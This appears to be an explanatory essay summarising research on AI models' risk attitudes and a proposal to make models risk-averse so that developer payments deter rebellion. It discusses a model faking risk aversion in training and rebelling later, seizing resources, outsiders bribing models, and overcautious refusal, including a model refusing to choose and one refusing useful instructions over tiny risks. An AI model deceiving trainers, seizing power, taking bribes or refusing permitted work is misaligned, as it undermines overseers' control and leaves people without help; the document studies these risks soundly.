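Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the risk attitudes that AI models already have. They asked each model to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and various sure amounts. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The last figure counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers and the model switched to the sure amount between 9 and 10. Newer models also gave more consistent answers when the wording changed. Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the option where it is higher.

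Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other newest models, and its answers varied more with the wording and format of the question. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

Another experiment used even bets that paid 50% more or less than their average, with averages from $10 to $10 million. As the stakes rose, the share of the average that Claude Opus 5 would give up to avoid the risk grew from about 5% to 15%. For GPT-5.6 it grew from zero to 8%, while Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral. A planner with a = 0.01 would give up about 1% at $10, 43% at $1,000 and almost 50%, the most possible, at $10 million. No single a describes Claude Opus 5 over this range, because the formula for even bets gives an a of about 0.04 per dollar at the lowest stakes and about 0.00000013 at the highest. Its caution grows with the stakes, but far too slowly for small payments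 to outweigh a chance of seizing everything.

Several models also chose differently depending on who would benefit, but not in the way proposed by Thornley and MacAskill, who want a model to be cautious with its own resources and to follow users' preferences when handling users' resources. Kimi K3 was more cautious when choosing for a person, valuing the 20-token gamble at 7.8 tokens, compared with 9.6 when choosing for itself. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, the best constitution for Gemma-4-31B came closer to the proposal. It raised the share of cautious choices about the model's own computing time from 23% to 81%, but raised the share about a user's money only from 21% to 26%.

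All these choices were hypothetical or for tokens, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict how a model acts when it can do real harm.

### Could the safeguard fail?

A model that already wanted vast resources could pretend to be risk-averse during training and rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple enough to teach early, before a model understands its situation well enough to deceive its trainers. They cite an experiment where GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. They also note that many goals are harmless if the model is averse to risk in resources, so training doesn't have to instil one specific goal. These are reasons to try the method, but the results so far show that even models with no apparent motive to deceive can learn the wrong kind of caution.

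A model might also reason its way out of its caution, since preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything looks foolish. Thornley and MacAskill reply that these preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the model through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Repetition doesn't undermine the preferences either, because a CARA planner that refuses one of Samuelson's bets also refuses a hundred of them. Many copies of a model therefore have one less reason to agree to gamble together.

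Payments may only delay a rebellion until the model is confident that it would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their argument fails for a model whose success is nearly certain. At a = 0.01, a model with a 99% chance of success (q) would accept $529 if it were 99.5% sure of being paid (p). That payment is affordable, but few promises are that reliable. They hope to make use of the time before such models exist, when less powerful models could accept payment to reveal that they are misaligned or to do safety research, which might help developers align their successors.

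A cautious model might refuse these deals too, because the developer could break its promise. At a = 0.01, that risk matters only if the model thinks payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion. Small risks of disaster are a harder problem, because for this model even a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 outweighs any possible gain. If the model cares about human welfare in the same way, it may refuse a useful instruction that slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

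Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment helps here as well, because the model could spend it on making a catastrophe less bad. Suppose the model expects to receive and spend the money in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe happens. Following an instruction could then make catastrophes almost ten times as likely without raising the chance of a catastrophe the model can do nothing about. But if the original risk is tiny, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the model would then have to be more than 99.9% sure of being able to use its payment. They therefore advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and prefer models that mainly follow instructions within set limits.

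If small payments can steer a model, someone other than the developer could make them. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a CARA model's choice depends more on how credible an offer is than on how large it is. If the model assigns a probability of 50% or less to an outsider keeping a promise to pay, a 51% chance of $394 from the developer beats any bribe. An outsider whom the model considers more likely to pay than the developer has the same advantage. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the outsider paying, a bribe of $190 beats any sum the developer could offer at 51%.
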